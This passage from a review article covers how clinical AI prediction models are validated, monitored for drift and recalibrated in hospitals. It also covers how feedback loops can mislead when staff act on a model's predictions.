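Van Calster and colleagues accept that consistently good, recent results from dozens of varied locations would be reassuring, though still no guarantee. They object to the habit of calling a model "validated" after one study, often because its AUROC was above 0.7 or 0.8, a cutoff for which they see no scientific basis. Collins and colleagues add that people may mistake "validated" for approval to use the model on patients.

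### Should local tests replace external ones?

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly. The hospital would start with past records, then run the model without showing clinicians its predictions and adjust it to the local data.

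Their main argument is that a model shouldn't be expected to work everywhere if its predictors reflect how a hospital operates, such as when staff order tests. If a readmission model did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they write, one would have to ask how that was possible, given how much patients and care differ. They add that Epic's move to local training already amounts to giving up on a universal model.

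Other researchers still defend external validation. *From bedside to bench* calls it essential for any tool meant for use outside the place where it was developed, while agreeing that no tool is ever fully validated and that researchers must repeat the tests. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* takes the middle position that the test should match the planned use. A hospital that builds a model for itself can rely on a silent trial and data from patients it treats later, but a developer who wants other hospitals to use the model needs results from several institutions.

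The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. When a hospital tests a model it has bought, the test is both local and external, since the model was developed without those patients' data. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local study before any hospital starts using a model. The two sides still differ on whether results from elsewhere are worth having at all.

A health system can answer some questions only with local data. Michigan, for instance, needed a far lower threshold for Epic's second sepsis model than the other three health systems did, and it could not have worked that out from their results, however carefully researchers had tested the model there.

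But outside tests can also provide more cases than a hospital has in its own records. A hospital with 5,000 stays a year and a sepsis rate of 2% has 100 cases a year, so it would need about three years to measure the O:E ratio as precisely as in the example above. By then the model may have drifted. Youssef and colleagues say that even a little local data helps to adapt a model, which is plausible, but it takes more data to show that the adapted model is well calibrated.

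Outside tests can also expose a model that works locally for a bad reason. Van Calster and colleagues describe a neural network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78 on patients held back for testing. The AUROC fell to 0.52 when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were matched for age, symptoms, other patient characteristics, scanner type and the priority of the X-ray order. A hospital that tested such a model on its own patients might get good results every year until it replaced a scanner.

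Results from many hospitals, reported separately for each, are the best guide to which models are worth testing locally. Youssef and colleagues are right that a few external tests are not enough for a model on the market, but that doesn't justify letting its developer skip them.

### How often do researchers do it, and what do they find?

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent count, found 572 studies of models that predict deterioration in intensive care. Of these, 84 (14.7%) tested the model at a hospital that had not contributed training data. The share rose from 7% in 2018 to about 24% by the end of the period. The AUROC was 0.037 lower on average in the external data. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies and rose by more than 0.05 in about one in twenty.

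The 2026 delirium review by Huang and colleagues found that 9 of 29 studies had only internal validation. In the seven studies with comparable figures, the mean AUROC fell from 0.845 in internal validation to 0.772 in external validation. The drop was worst for a set of intensive care models from South Korea. The best of them had an AUROC of 0.919 internally, but none exceeded 0.721 at another hospital.

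Bakhit, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, reviewed 13 studies of models that predict kidney injury one or two days ahead. AUROCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.99 internally and from 0.58 to 0.87 on patients from other places or later periods. Nobody had externally tested the model that scored 0.99. Another model scored 0.72 on its own data, 0.58 in a large American database and 0.80 at a Chinese hospital. A developer who had run only one of the external tests would have concluded either that the model was nearly useless or that it performed better on external data than on its own.

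External validation is more common in some fields. *End-of-life prognostic models in advanced cancer* reports that researchers had externally validated 46% of the models it covered. Most of these validations tested a few simple scores, one of which has 16 external studies from 10 countries. Testing a few scores repeatedly is much closer to what Van Calster and colleagues ask for than testing many new models once each.

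### How a validation can mislead

Researchers often test a model on whatever data they can get. In Rockenschaub and colleagues' review, 83% of the studies with external validation used MIMIC or eICU, two public American databases, and 43% used no other data. A model that works on both may still fail in a small hospital or another country. Collins and colleagues warn that data chosen for convenience gives limited and often misleading information about the patients a model is meant for.

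Studies often report AUROC without assessing calibration. All but two of the 84 intensive care studies reported an AUROC, but only 15 of the 29 delirium studies and 2 of the 13 kidney studies assessed calibration. In one of those two kidney studies, from Taiwan, the model had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.87 at other hospitals, but a calibration plot showed that it overestimated risk, which AUROC does not measure.

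Developers who test their own models can choose the patients, the threshold and how to count correct alerts. Independent tests are rare. *Artificial intelligence in the risk prediction models of cardiovascular disease* found none among 486 models, and *Prediction Models for Maternal and Offspring Short‐ and Long‐Term Outcomes*, a review of models for women with diabetes in pregnancy, found none among 103.

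Commercial models often perform worse in independent tests than in the vendor's own. Bakhit and colleagues found only one independent test of a vendor's model, in which Epic's kidney injury model had an AUROC of 0.76, below the company's estimates. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) examined a model in use at two children's emergency departments, where about 3 in 1,000 visits involved sepsis. That model also performed worse than its vendor had reported once the researchers accounted for the actual alert threshold and when each alert appeared. Children still received fluids about 17 minutes sooner after the hospitals introduced the alerts, so a disappointing validation doesn't prove that a model is useless.

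**Selective publication.** Some journals require every paper on a new model to include an external validation. Van Calster and colleagues suspect this encourages researchers to report one favorable result and leave out the others. Weak models may also never be externally validated. In the cardiovascular review, none of the models with an AUROC below 0.7 had been. Rockenschaub and colleagues saw no obvious sign of publication bias in intensive care, but a review of published studies can't count unpublished tests.

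Selection can also make the average drop look worse than it is. If developers externally test only the models with the best internal results, some of those results will have been high by chance and won't be repeated in new patients.

### TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI

Readers can spot many of these problems if the paper describes what the researchers did. TRIPOD, published in 2015, is a checklist of 22 items that every paper on a prediction model should report, and TRIPOD+AI updates it for machine learning. The items include where the data came from, how the researchers validated the model and under what conditions their claims about accuracy apply, according to *TRIAGE*. Mansmann notes that they also include references to competing models and a justification for building a new one. A related checklist, TRIPOD-Cluster, covers data from several hospitals and includes how much performance differed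 between them.

TRIPOD+AI concerns reporting, so a badly designed study can satisfy it by describing its faults accurately. PROBAST+AI is for judging whether a study's results are likely to be biased. Like the original PROBAST, it covers four areas:

- Participants: whether the data and the patients suit the model's purpose.
- Predictors: whether staff would have each one at the time of the prediction. Diagnosis codes from the same stay fail here.
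- Outcome: whether the researchers defined and measured it in the same way for everyone.
- Analysis: whether there were enough patients, how the researchers handled missing data, and whether they checked calibration as well as discrimination.

The newer version has separate questions for how developers built a model and how researchers tested it.

Evidence on compliance is mostly indirect, but it isn't encouraging. Riley, Ensor and colleagues cite a review of 78 external validations from 2010, before either checklist existed, in which 68% did not report calibration. Among more recent studies, about a quarter of the externally validated intensive care studies and 7 of the 29 delirium studies did not say how they handled missing data. Using the original PROBAST, Huang and colleagues rated the risk of bias as low in 8 delirium studies, high in 11 and unclear in 10, usually because the paper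 omitted information.

The ratings also depend on who applies the checklist. Huang and colleagues counted poor or missing calibration checks against four of the studies they rated as high risk. Bakhit and colleagues rated five kidney studies as low risk, although four of them reported no calibration.

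## How should a hospital test, monitor and update a model?

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 stays a month, and the patient develops acute kidney injury in 5% of them. The hospital has bought a model that estimates this risk at the end of the first day and that did well at other hospitals. A pharmacist will review the drugs of high-risk patients and stop any that could harm the kidneys.

### Connecting the model and running it silently

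The hospital's data staff first find the local field for each of the model's inputs and check its units, codes and when its values become available. They then compare their patients' data with the developer's. If 20% of the developer's patients received a certain antibiotic and none of the hospital's did, the most likely explanation is that the two sites code the drug differently, as with vancomycin in the Kansas model.

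The next step is silent running, in which the model scores live patients but staff don't see the scores. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes a year of silent running at the University of Michigan, using a model that predicts infection with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that patients often catch in hospital. The researchers scored 26,864 hospital stays live, then extracted the same stays from the research database and scored them again.

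| | Past records, 2019–20 | Past records, 2020–21 | Live data, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 |
| Brier score | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 |

The first two columns differ only in the year, and the last two only in the source of the data. The drop in AUROC therefore came from using live data, though it was small enough to be due to chance. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. It got worse mainly because the year changed.

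These Brier scores are very high for an infection that occurred in 0.7% of stays, although Ötles and colleagues call the model's calibration fair. Giving every patient a risk of 0.7% would produce a Brier score of about 0.007. Doctors could have used the model's scores to rank patients, but not as probabilities of infection.

The comparison also helped the researchers find faults. The biggest was in patients' medication history, which the live system combined from two sources because the research database was up to a week behind. Substituting the database's version raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787 in the first half of the study. The live system also failed to run on 10 of 356 days. Of the 46 stays with very different live and reconstructed scores, 41 had many days without a live score.

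Sometimes the gap is much larger. *The silent trial* describes a model with an AUROC of 0.90 on past data and 0.50 on live data. After its developers dealt with changes in the data and added clinically relevant inputs, it reached 0.85 on the data from the first silent trial and 0.91 in a second one. They needed the second trial because their fixes might have worked only for the patients in the first. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models on live records, points out that silent running can also reveal when developers chose a test population using information recorded after the time of prediction.

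A silent run has to last long enough to produce a useful number of outcomes. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports monthly results from a six-month silent run of a length-of-stay model at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The run included 1,052 admissions, or only about 175 a month. In the imaginary hospital, three months would provide 3,000 stays and 150 kidney injuries, enough to measure the ratio of observed to expected injuries to within about 16%.

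### Choosing a threshold and deciding when to stop

The silent run also shows how much work each threshold would create. The monthly averages might look like this:

| Threshold | Patients flagged | Injuries caught (of 50) | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 300 | 40 | 13% |
| 10% | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| 20% | 60 | 18 | 30% |

If the pharmacist has time for five reviews a day, the hospital can use the 10% threshold. But suppose its doctors think that missing an injury is as bad as doing 19 unnecessary reviews, which corresponds to a threshold of 5%. Lowering the threshold to 5% would add 150 reviews a month and catch 10 more injuries, with 14 unnecessary reviews for each. The doctors would accept up to 19, so the hospital has a case for hiring a second pharmacist. If it can't afford one, it should at least know that it is missing 20 injuries a month at the 10% threshold.

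Some hospitals start from the PPV instead. For a model that predicts death within 60 days of admission, clinicians asked for a PPV of 75%, or one false alarm in four alerts (*Development, implementation, and prospective validation of a model to predict 60-day end-of-life*). That rule limits wasted effort but not the number of missed patients. The live test recorded outcomes only for flagged patients, so it could not measure how many the model missed.

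*Accelerating health system innovation* describes a broader procedure at Duke University. Clinical experts set targets relative to current practice before anyone develops a model. Besides the usual accuracy figures, the team later measures how many alerts occur per shift, how long each one takes, and the consequences of false alarms and missed cases.

The hospital should also write down in advance which results would end the project, because people are tempted to explain away bad results after months of work. For the kidney model, the hospital might stop if the PPV at the chosen threshold were below 15%, if the pharmacist found as many injuries by choosing patients without the model, or if live and reconstructed scores still disagreed after a second silent run.

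*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) gives an example of criteria fixed in advance, including an AUROC of at least 0.85 and a calibration error of at most 0.10 on outside data. Five models of chronic kidney disease had AUROCs of 1.00 on 61 test patients but only 0.48 to 0.58 on 97 patients from the Boston database, so none passed. The outside test was deliberately harsh, since 7 of the 24 inputs were missing and had to be filled with typical values from the training data.

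Eniolade scores models by adding up points for eight criteria, which is risky. Every model earned two points because its code was public, and four earned two more for giving definite answers, although about three quarters of those answers were wrong. A hospital would do better to reject any model that fails an essential requirement.

### Watching the inputs

After the model goes live, the hospital can monitor its inputs, the outcomes it predicts, or both. Inputs are available the same day, so staff can check daily how many patients the model scored, how often each input was missing, and the average predicted risk. A broken data feed or a new drug code should show up within days.

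More elaborate methods compare whole distributions. The software *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance between data from two periods on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the share of patients with a lactate result fell from 50% to 10%, the distance for that item would be 0.38. This distance doesn't measure whether predictions have become worse, so the software can also train models on one period and test them on others.

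Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, tested a way to monitor a model without knowing patients' outcomes, using data from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their system used a moving 14-day window to compare a mortality model's outputs for recent patients with its outputs for earlier ones. It detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, after which the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. It also detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19. It detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, possibly because the switch had little effect on the model.

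Input monitoring would still miss a change like the fall in deaths that made EuroSCORE wrong. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a method that estimates calibration from features of new patients, such as their average risk score, without waiting for outcomes. The method has the same weakness because it assumes that the link between those features and calibration has not changed.

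### Watching the outcomes

Comparing predictions with outcomes is the only direct way to check calibration, but it is slow. For a model that predicts 30-day readmission, staff have to wait at least 30 days after discharge, and the hospital may not hear about readmissions to other hospitals. Counting outcomes as they arrive also biases the results. Among patients admitted last week, those who have already gone home are mostly the healthier ones, so early figures will make the model seem to overpredict death. Staff can avoid this by waiting until every patient admitted in a given week has had the full follow-up time.

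A change in the outcome rate may also reflect a change in how staff record the outcome, as with delirium in Bad Oeynhausen. Once staff act on predictions, they may prevent some of the outcomes the model predicted.

Small numbers are the biggest obstacle. Suppose the kidney model still predicts an average risk of 5%, but better care has lowered the true rate to 4%. To have an 80% chance of noticing this with the usual 5% significance test, the hospital needs

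n = [1.96 · √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 · √(0.04 × 0.96)]² / (0.05 − 0.04)² ≈ 3,500 patients.

Among 3,500 patients, the model predicts 175 injuries. If the true rate were still 5%, the actual count would usually be within 25 of that, so the hospital would raise an alarm at 150 or fewer. If the true rate had fallen to 4%, the count would average 140, and the hospital would raise the alarm about 80% of the time.

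This hospital would need three and a half months of patient data, and one with 200 stays a month would need nearly a year and a half. Comparing two periods with each other, rather than one period with the model's predictions, takes about 6,700 patients in each period because both rates are then uncertain.

### Control charts

Checking a model more often raises the chance of a false alarm. A hospital that runs a 5% significance test every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing has changed. If it tests 20 models this way, it should expect about 12 false alarms a year.

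A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart makes frequent checks possible by adding up small pieces of evidence. After each patient, the hospital calculates

S_new = max(0, S_old + w),

where w is the logarithm of how likely the patient's outcome would be if the risk had changed, divided by how likely it would be if it had not. For a patient with a predicted risk of 5%, a kidney injury gives w = ln(0.04 / 0.05) = −0.223, and no injury gives w = ln(0.96 / 0.95) = +0.0105. While the true rate is 5%, injuries are frequent enough to keep pulling the sum back toward zero. At 4%, it rises by about 1.1 per 1,000 patients. The hospital raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit.

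If every patient had a predicted risk of 5% and outcomes were known at once, the results at 1,000 stays a month would be roughly as follows:

| Alarm limit | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to notice the drop to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 months | 1.9 months |
| 4 | 3.7 years | 2.8 months |
| 5 | 10.6 years | 3.6 months |

Hospitals need a separate chart to detect a rise in risk. Statisticians have long used related methods to monitor doctors. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) mentions sequential tests that researchers applied in hindsight to deaths after children's heart surgery in Bristol and to deaths among the patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of his patients. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) extends the CUSUM chart to monitor calibration more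 generally.

The right alarm limit depends on local data. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of methods for monitoring differences between patient groups, tested three limits in 48 simulated runs and recommends none of them as a default. It advises hospitals to decide first how often they can tolerate a false alarm, then set the limit using a stable period of their own data. It also warns that average detection times can make a strict limit look better than it is, because they exclude runs in which the chart never detected the change.

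### Sliding windows

A hospital can also recalculate the calibration error over its latest patients, say the last 2,000. A short window gives noisy results, while a long one can hide recent changes because it includes more of the earlier patients.

*Detection of calibration drift in clinical prediction models to inform model updating* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that checks for drift without using a fixed-length window of data. The program keeps a running calibration curve and adjusts it slightly after each outcome. For each patient, it records the error, which is the distance between the predicted risk and the curve. It then looks for a point that divides the stored errors into an older and a newer part whose averages differ by more than chance would explain.

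Suppose the average error is 1 percentage point among the oldest 3,000 patients in the window and 3 points among the latest 1,000. If that difference is too large to be chance, the program reports drift and drops the older 3,000 patients from the window. The hospital can use the remaining 1,000 to update the model. In simulations, most of the remaining patients came from after the drift began.

After an alarm, the hospital should first look for the cause. If the laboratory has changed its units, the hospital should convert them back. Recalibrating the model instead would hide the fault and cause new errors once someone fixed it.

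### The ladder of updates

If the model itself is out of date, the hospital can choose among four increasingly large changes:

1. **Adjust the intercept.** Correcting the drop from 5% to 4% means multiplying every patient's predicted odds by 0.79, which turns a predicted risk of 10% into 8.1%. With about 100 kidney injuries, the hospital can estimate it to within roughly 20%, and with 400, to within 10%.

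2. **Adjust the intercept and slope.** This also corrects the spread of the predictions. The slope needs more data: in Riley and colleagues' COVID-19 example, more than twice as many patients as the O:E ratio.

3. **Refit the coefficients.** The predictors stay the same, but the computer calculates all their weights again. This can correct the order of patients, which the smaller changes leave as it was. It needs many outcomes for each weight.

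4. **Rebuild the model.** The developer chooses the predictors and perhaps the method again, and needs as much data as for a new model. Epic's recommended minimum of 35,000 encounters for local training would take the imaginary hospital almost three years to collect.

A closed testing procedure helps a hospital choose the smallest sufficient change. The hospital first compares the fully refitted model with the original, and keeps the original if the refitted model doesn't fit the new data significantly better. Otherwise, it compares the refitted model with one that has only a new intercept, and then with one that has a new intercept and slope. It uses the first simpler model that the refitted one doesn't fit significantly better than.

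### What happened when researchers compared the options

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested these strategies on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They built the model with data from American patients from 2007 to 2009, of whom 17.8% died, and applied it to 10,948 patients from 2010 to 2015, of whom 13.2% died. They updated it every quarter, using data from either the latest quarter or the latest eight quarters.

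| Strategy | Weights re-estimated | AUROC, newest quarter | Slope, newest quarter | Slope, newest eight quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Intercept | 1 | 0.605 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.601 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Closed testing | Varies | 0.575 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Full refit | 15 | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.76 |

An average quarter had only 60 deaths, or four for each of the model's 15 weights. Refitting therefore mostly adjusted the weights to chance variation, and differences between the refitted model's predictions were almost meaningless. Closed testing did not reliably prevent this, because it selected a full refit in 5 of the 24 quarters.

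The study also gave every strategy outcome data that no hospital would have in time. It updated the model with patients from one quarter and tested it on those from the next, but a hospital would have to wait another three quarters to know whether the first group had survived for a year. The comparison between strategies is probably still sound, but quarterly updates are likely to help less in practice.

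The case for automatic updating is stronger when a disease changes quickly. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) studied 34,912 COVID-19 patients at 12 New York hospitals. Survival at 28 days rose from 77% in earlier patients to 89% in later ones. Without updates, the model's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.772 to 0.758, but its average calibration error grew from 4.7 to 11.9 percentage points.

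One system checked the latest 2,000 patients after every 500 new ones and updated the model if the error was above 3 points. Adjusting the intercept and slope reduced the overall error to 1.6 points. Adjusting only the intercept, a single number, reduced it to 2.1 and achieved 95% of the improvement. Refitting all the weights reduced it to 1.4. The researchers tuned the 2,000-patient window and the 3-point limit, so another hospital might do slightly worse with the same settings.

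Newer methods try to use data from recent patients without discarding what the model learned from older ones. In *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2022) trained one kidney injury model on old data and another on new data, then combined their predictions with logistic regression. Among 141,696 Kansas patients, the combination consistently did better than refitted models.

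In the Toronto study, Subasri and colleagues found that updating after a detected shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals. But they report an AUROC gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic, which is hard to believe because the unchanged model's AUROC would then have been at most 0.56, barely better than guessing.

### Repairing a malnutrition model

Eniolade cites a deployed model that needed recalibration. Since 2020, five Mount Sinai hospitals in New York have used a random forest called MUST-Plus to estimate daily which patients are malnourished. Dietitians use the predictions to decide whom to see first. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (Liou, Scott and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions with the dietitians' diagnoses.

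The model ranked patients fairly well (AUROC 0.81), but its calibration intercept was −1.17, so patients with a predicted risk of 50% had an actual risk of about 24%. It overestimated risk more for women than for men. Liou and colleagues estimated a correction from about 49,600 patients seen in 2021 and 2022, then tested it on 17,278 patients from 2023.

| | Original | New intercept | New intercept and slope |
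|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration intercept | −1.17 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| Calibration slope | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0.88 |
| Average error, percentage points | 19 | 4 | 1 |

The correction also reduced sensitivity from 75% to 35%, and to 27% for women. A drop from 75% to 35% would mean missing about 1,600 more of the 4,005 malnourished patients in the 2023 data. The correction lowered most of the predictions, but the hospitals' thresholds, which ranged from 44% to 58%, evidently did not change. A hospital with a threshold of 50% could have flagged the same patients as before by lowering it to about 24%. Liou and colleagues expect lower thresholds to restore sensitivity, but they did not test this.

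Another reason for caution is that the study includes only patients whom a dietitian assessed, and the model had helped to choose them. The study also uses each patient's highest daily prediction, which will tend to exaggerate the overestimate, so the correction could make ordinary daily predictions too low. Liou and colleagues tested the correction on past records, so how it would work on the wards is still unknown.

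### How often to update, and what a small hospital can afford

Frequent updates can make a good model worse. In a simulation with a constant event rate, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that updated models ended up slightly less well calibrated than one that was never updated. When the event rate changed, updating kept the calibration intercept closer to zero. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020), where Davis and Greevy developed their drift detector, also describes fixed update schedules as inefficient and sometimes harmful.

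*Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) favors models that update continually but acknowledges several drawbacks. A patient whose condition hasn't changed may get a different predicted risk from one day to the next. Each version is in use too briefly for anyone to validate it, so researchers have to validate the updating system as a whole. Comparisons between surgeons or hospitals need a common standard, which a constantly changing model can't provide.

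For most hospitals, the sensible compromise is to monitor continuously but update only when there is good evidence of drift. Software can calculate a new intercept automatically. Before the updated model goes live, someone should check that it performs better than the old one on patients whose data were not used in the update, convert the threshold to match, and keep the old version in case it needs to be restored.

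Even this requires staff and money that a small hospital may not have. A hospital with 200 stays a month and a 5% rate of kidney injury has 120 injuries a year, so an annual check can measure the O:E ratio only to within about 17%. It can still check daily for missing inputs, which doesn't require outcome data, and decide once a year whether to change the intercept, but it can't safely refit the model on its own. A group of similar hospitals could pool their data to update the slope and the weights, while each hospital sets its own intercept. A hospital that can't manage the daily and yearly checks, even with help from the vendor or a larger hospital nearby, can't tell when its model has stopped working.

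## How can a model be judged once it changes the care it predicts?

Comparing predicted risks with outcomes is a fair test of a model only if the predictions don't affect the outcomes. But hospitals buy models so that staff will act on the predictions, and if their actions work, the outcomes change.

Suppose a well-calibrated model predicts a 40% risk of kidney injury for each of 100 patients. The pharmacist stops their harmful drugs, which halves the risk, and 20 patients develop an injury instead of 40. The ratio of observed to expected injuries (O:E) is now 0.5. On a control chart, this looks the same as a model that has drifted and predicts twice the true risk.

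### What retraining does

If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version will predict a 20% risk for the same kind of patient. Suppose the pharmacist reviews everyone with a predicted risk of at least 30%:

| Version | Predicted risk | Pharmacist reviews? | Injuries per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | Yes | 20 |
| Retrained once | 20% | No | 40 |
| Retrained twice | 40% | Yes | 20 |

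Each retrained version fits its own training records perfectly. But under every second version, patients who need the review no longer get it, and 20 more of them are injured.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, prove that predictions can swing between two values like this when staff respond sharply to the predicted risk. When staff respond more gradually, the predictions can settle at a value that includes the predictions' own effect. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, give the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, and whose predicted risk settles at about 30%.

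The exact figure depends on how staff respond. If they give the full treatment at a predicted risk of 50% and proportionally less below that, successive versions will predict 50%, 10%, 42%, 16% and 37%, and eventually settle at about 28%. That prediction is correct, but the patient gets little more than half of the treatment that could have lowered the risk to 10%.

Retraining can also hide a single risk factor. Liley and colleagues describe a score which shows that a certain drug raises the risk of an emergency admission, so doctors take patients off it. The records still list the drug, because the patients were taking it when the software calculated their scores, but fewer of them later need emergency care. A new version trained on these records will underestimate the drug's danger.

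Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argue in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019) that the more effective a model and the treatment it prompts are, the faster the model will appear to deteriorate. They warn that refitting may not be the best response, and recommend including the treatment in the model.

### How much damage could this do?

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), simulated the effect using data from 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. Their models predicted death or kidney injury in the first five days, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). The researchers varied how often clinicians followed the predictions and how well the treatment worked. In the first two scenarios, they measured specificity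 with sensitivity fixed at 90%.

| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model of death, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses a kidney injury model, then builds a model of death | The model of death loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

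A drop in specificity from 80% to 60% would be well within the first range. Among 1,000 admissions with 100 deaths, it would raise the number of false alarms from 180 to 360.

The likely reason is that patients whom staff saved when they were close to death appear in the new records as survivors. A model trained on those records is worse at distinguishing patients who die from those who survive, so it has to flag more survivors to catch 90% of the deaths. In the second scenario, preventing kidney injuries also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed, so the later model underestimates the danger of early signs of kidney trouble. When two models are in use at once, acting on one's predictions makes the other out of date. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* notes that updating the predictions would require new data, which can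 be expensive or impractical to gather.

Vaid and colleagues conclude that no single way of updating models seems to work in every case. The ranges are wide mainly because hospitals rarely know in advance how often staff will follow a model or how much good it will do. The damage is probably small for many current alerts. When four health systems switched to Epic's second sepsis model, for example, sepsis did not become significantly rarer.

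### Predictions that make themselves come true

The opposite problem occurs when doctors respond to a poor prognosis by treating a patient less. It is more dangerous because the model still looks accurate.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor grows, and treats only the patients with the better prognosis. Those are the patients with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats the wrong patients.

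With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind, the result might look like this:

| | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumors treated | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's AUROC rises because the two groups now differ more.

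van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when this happens in a simple case. The model has one yes-or-no predictor, the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, and it now treats only patients on one side of a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same. If the hospital treats the patients with the better prognosis and the treatment helps both groups, the AUROC can't fall. Whether the new policy does harm depends on what the hospital did before. If it used to treat everyone, it has taken a helpful treatment away from the patients with the worse prognosis. If it used to treat no one, it has given some patients a helpful treatment, and the AUROC rises all the same.

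The same reasoning covers the other combinations:

| Treated before | Treated now | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone | High-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Low-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

Most hospital alerts resemble the first row, since they prompt extra care for high-risk patients. For these alerts, a falling AUROC can be a sign of success. These conditions don't include the model's accuracy on past records, so even an excellent external validation can't rule out harm.

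The last row is the most worrying in intensive care, where doctors sometimes have to ration treatment. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital's records won't show the improvement, because none of these patients receive ECMO.

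A low predicted risk can also mislead. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a model meant to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. It gave patients with asthma a low risk of death, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. Sending them home would have deprived them of that treatment.

### Does calibration reveal the harm?

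In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would at least show that something had changed, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumors would survive and only 20% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then treatment either hasn't changed or has changed only where it makes no difference to the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

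A model can stay well calibrated after deployment and still be useful. If it led doctors to stop giving a treatment that had severe side effects and didn't improve survival, its survival predictions would stay well calibrated and patients would be better off. A manager can also use a well-calibrated model to plan beds without changing anyone's treatment. But a hospital that hopes to prevent the kidney injuries its model predicts should expect the model's calibration to get worse.

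Retraining would remove this warning. A retrained radiotherapy model would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumors and be perfectly calibrated, which would give doctors even more reason to withhold the treatment.

### Recording what staff did

The easiest remedy is to record every alert, who saw it and what they did next. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that a model that seems to overestimate risk may be working if staff usually follow its recommendations, but drift is more likely if they ignore its alerts.

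These records don't make it safe to retrain on the flagged patients whom staff left untreated, a shortcut that Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn against. Staff probably left many of them untreated because the patients looked healthier than their scores suggested, so a model trained on them would underestimate the risk for everyone else. The records also omit some of what staff do in response to a score.

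### Predicting the outcome under a stated treatment

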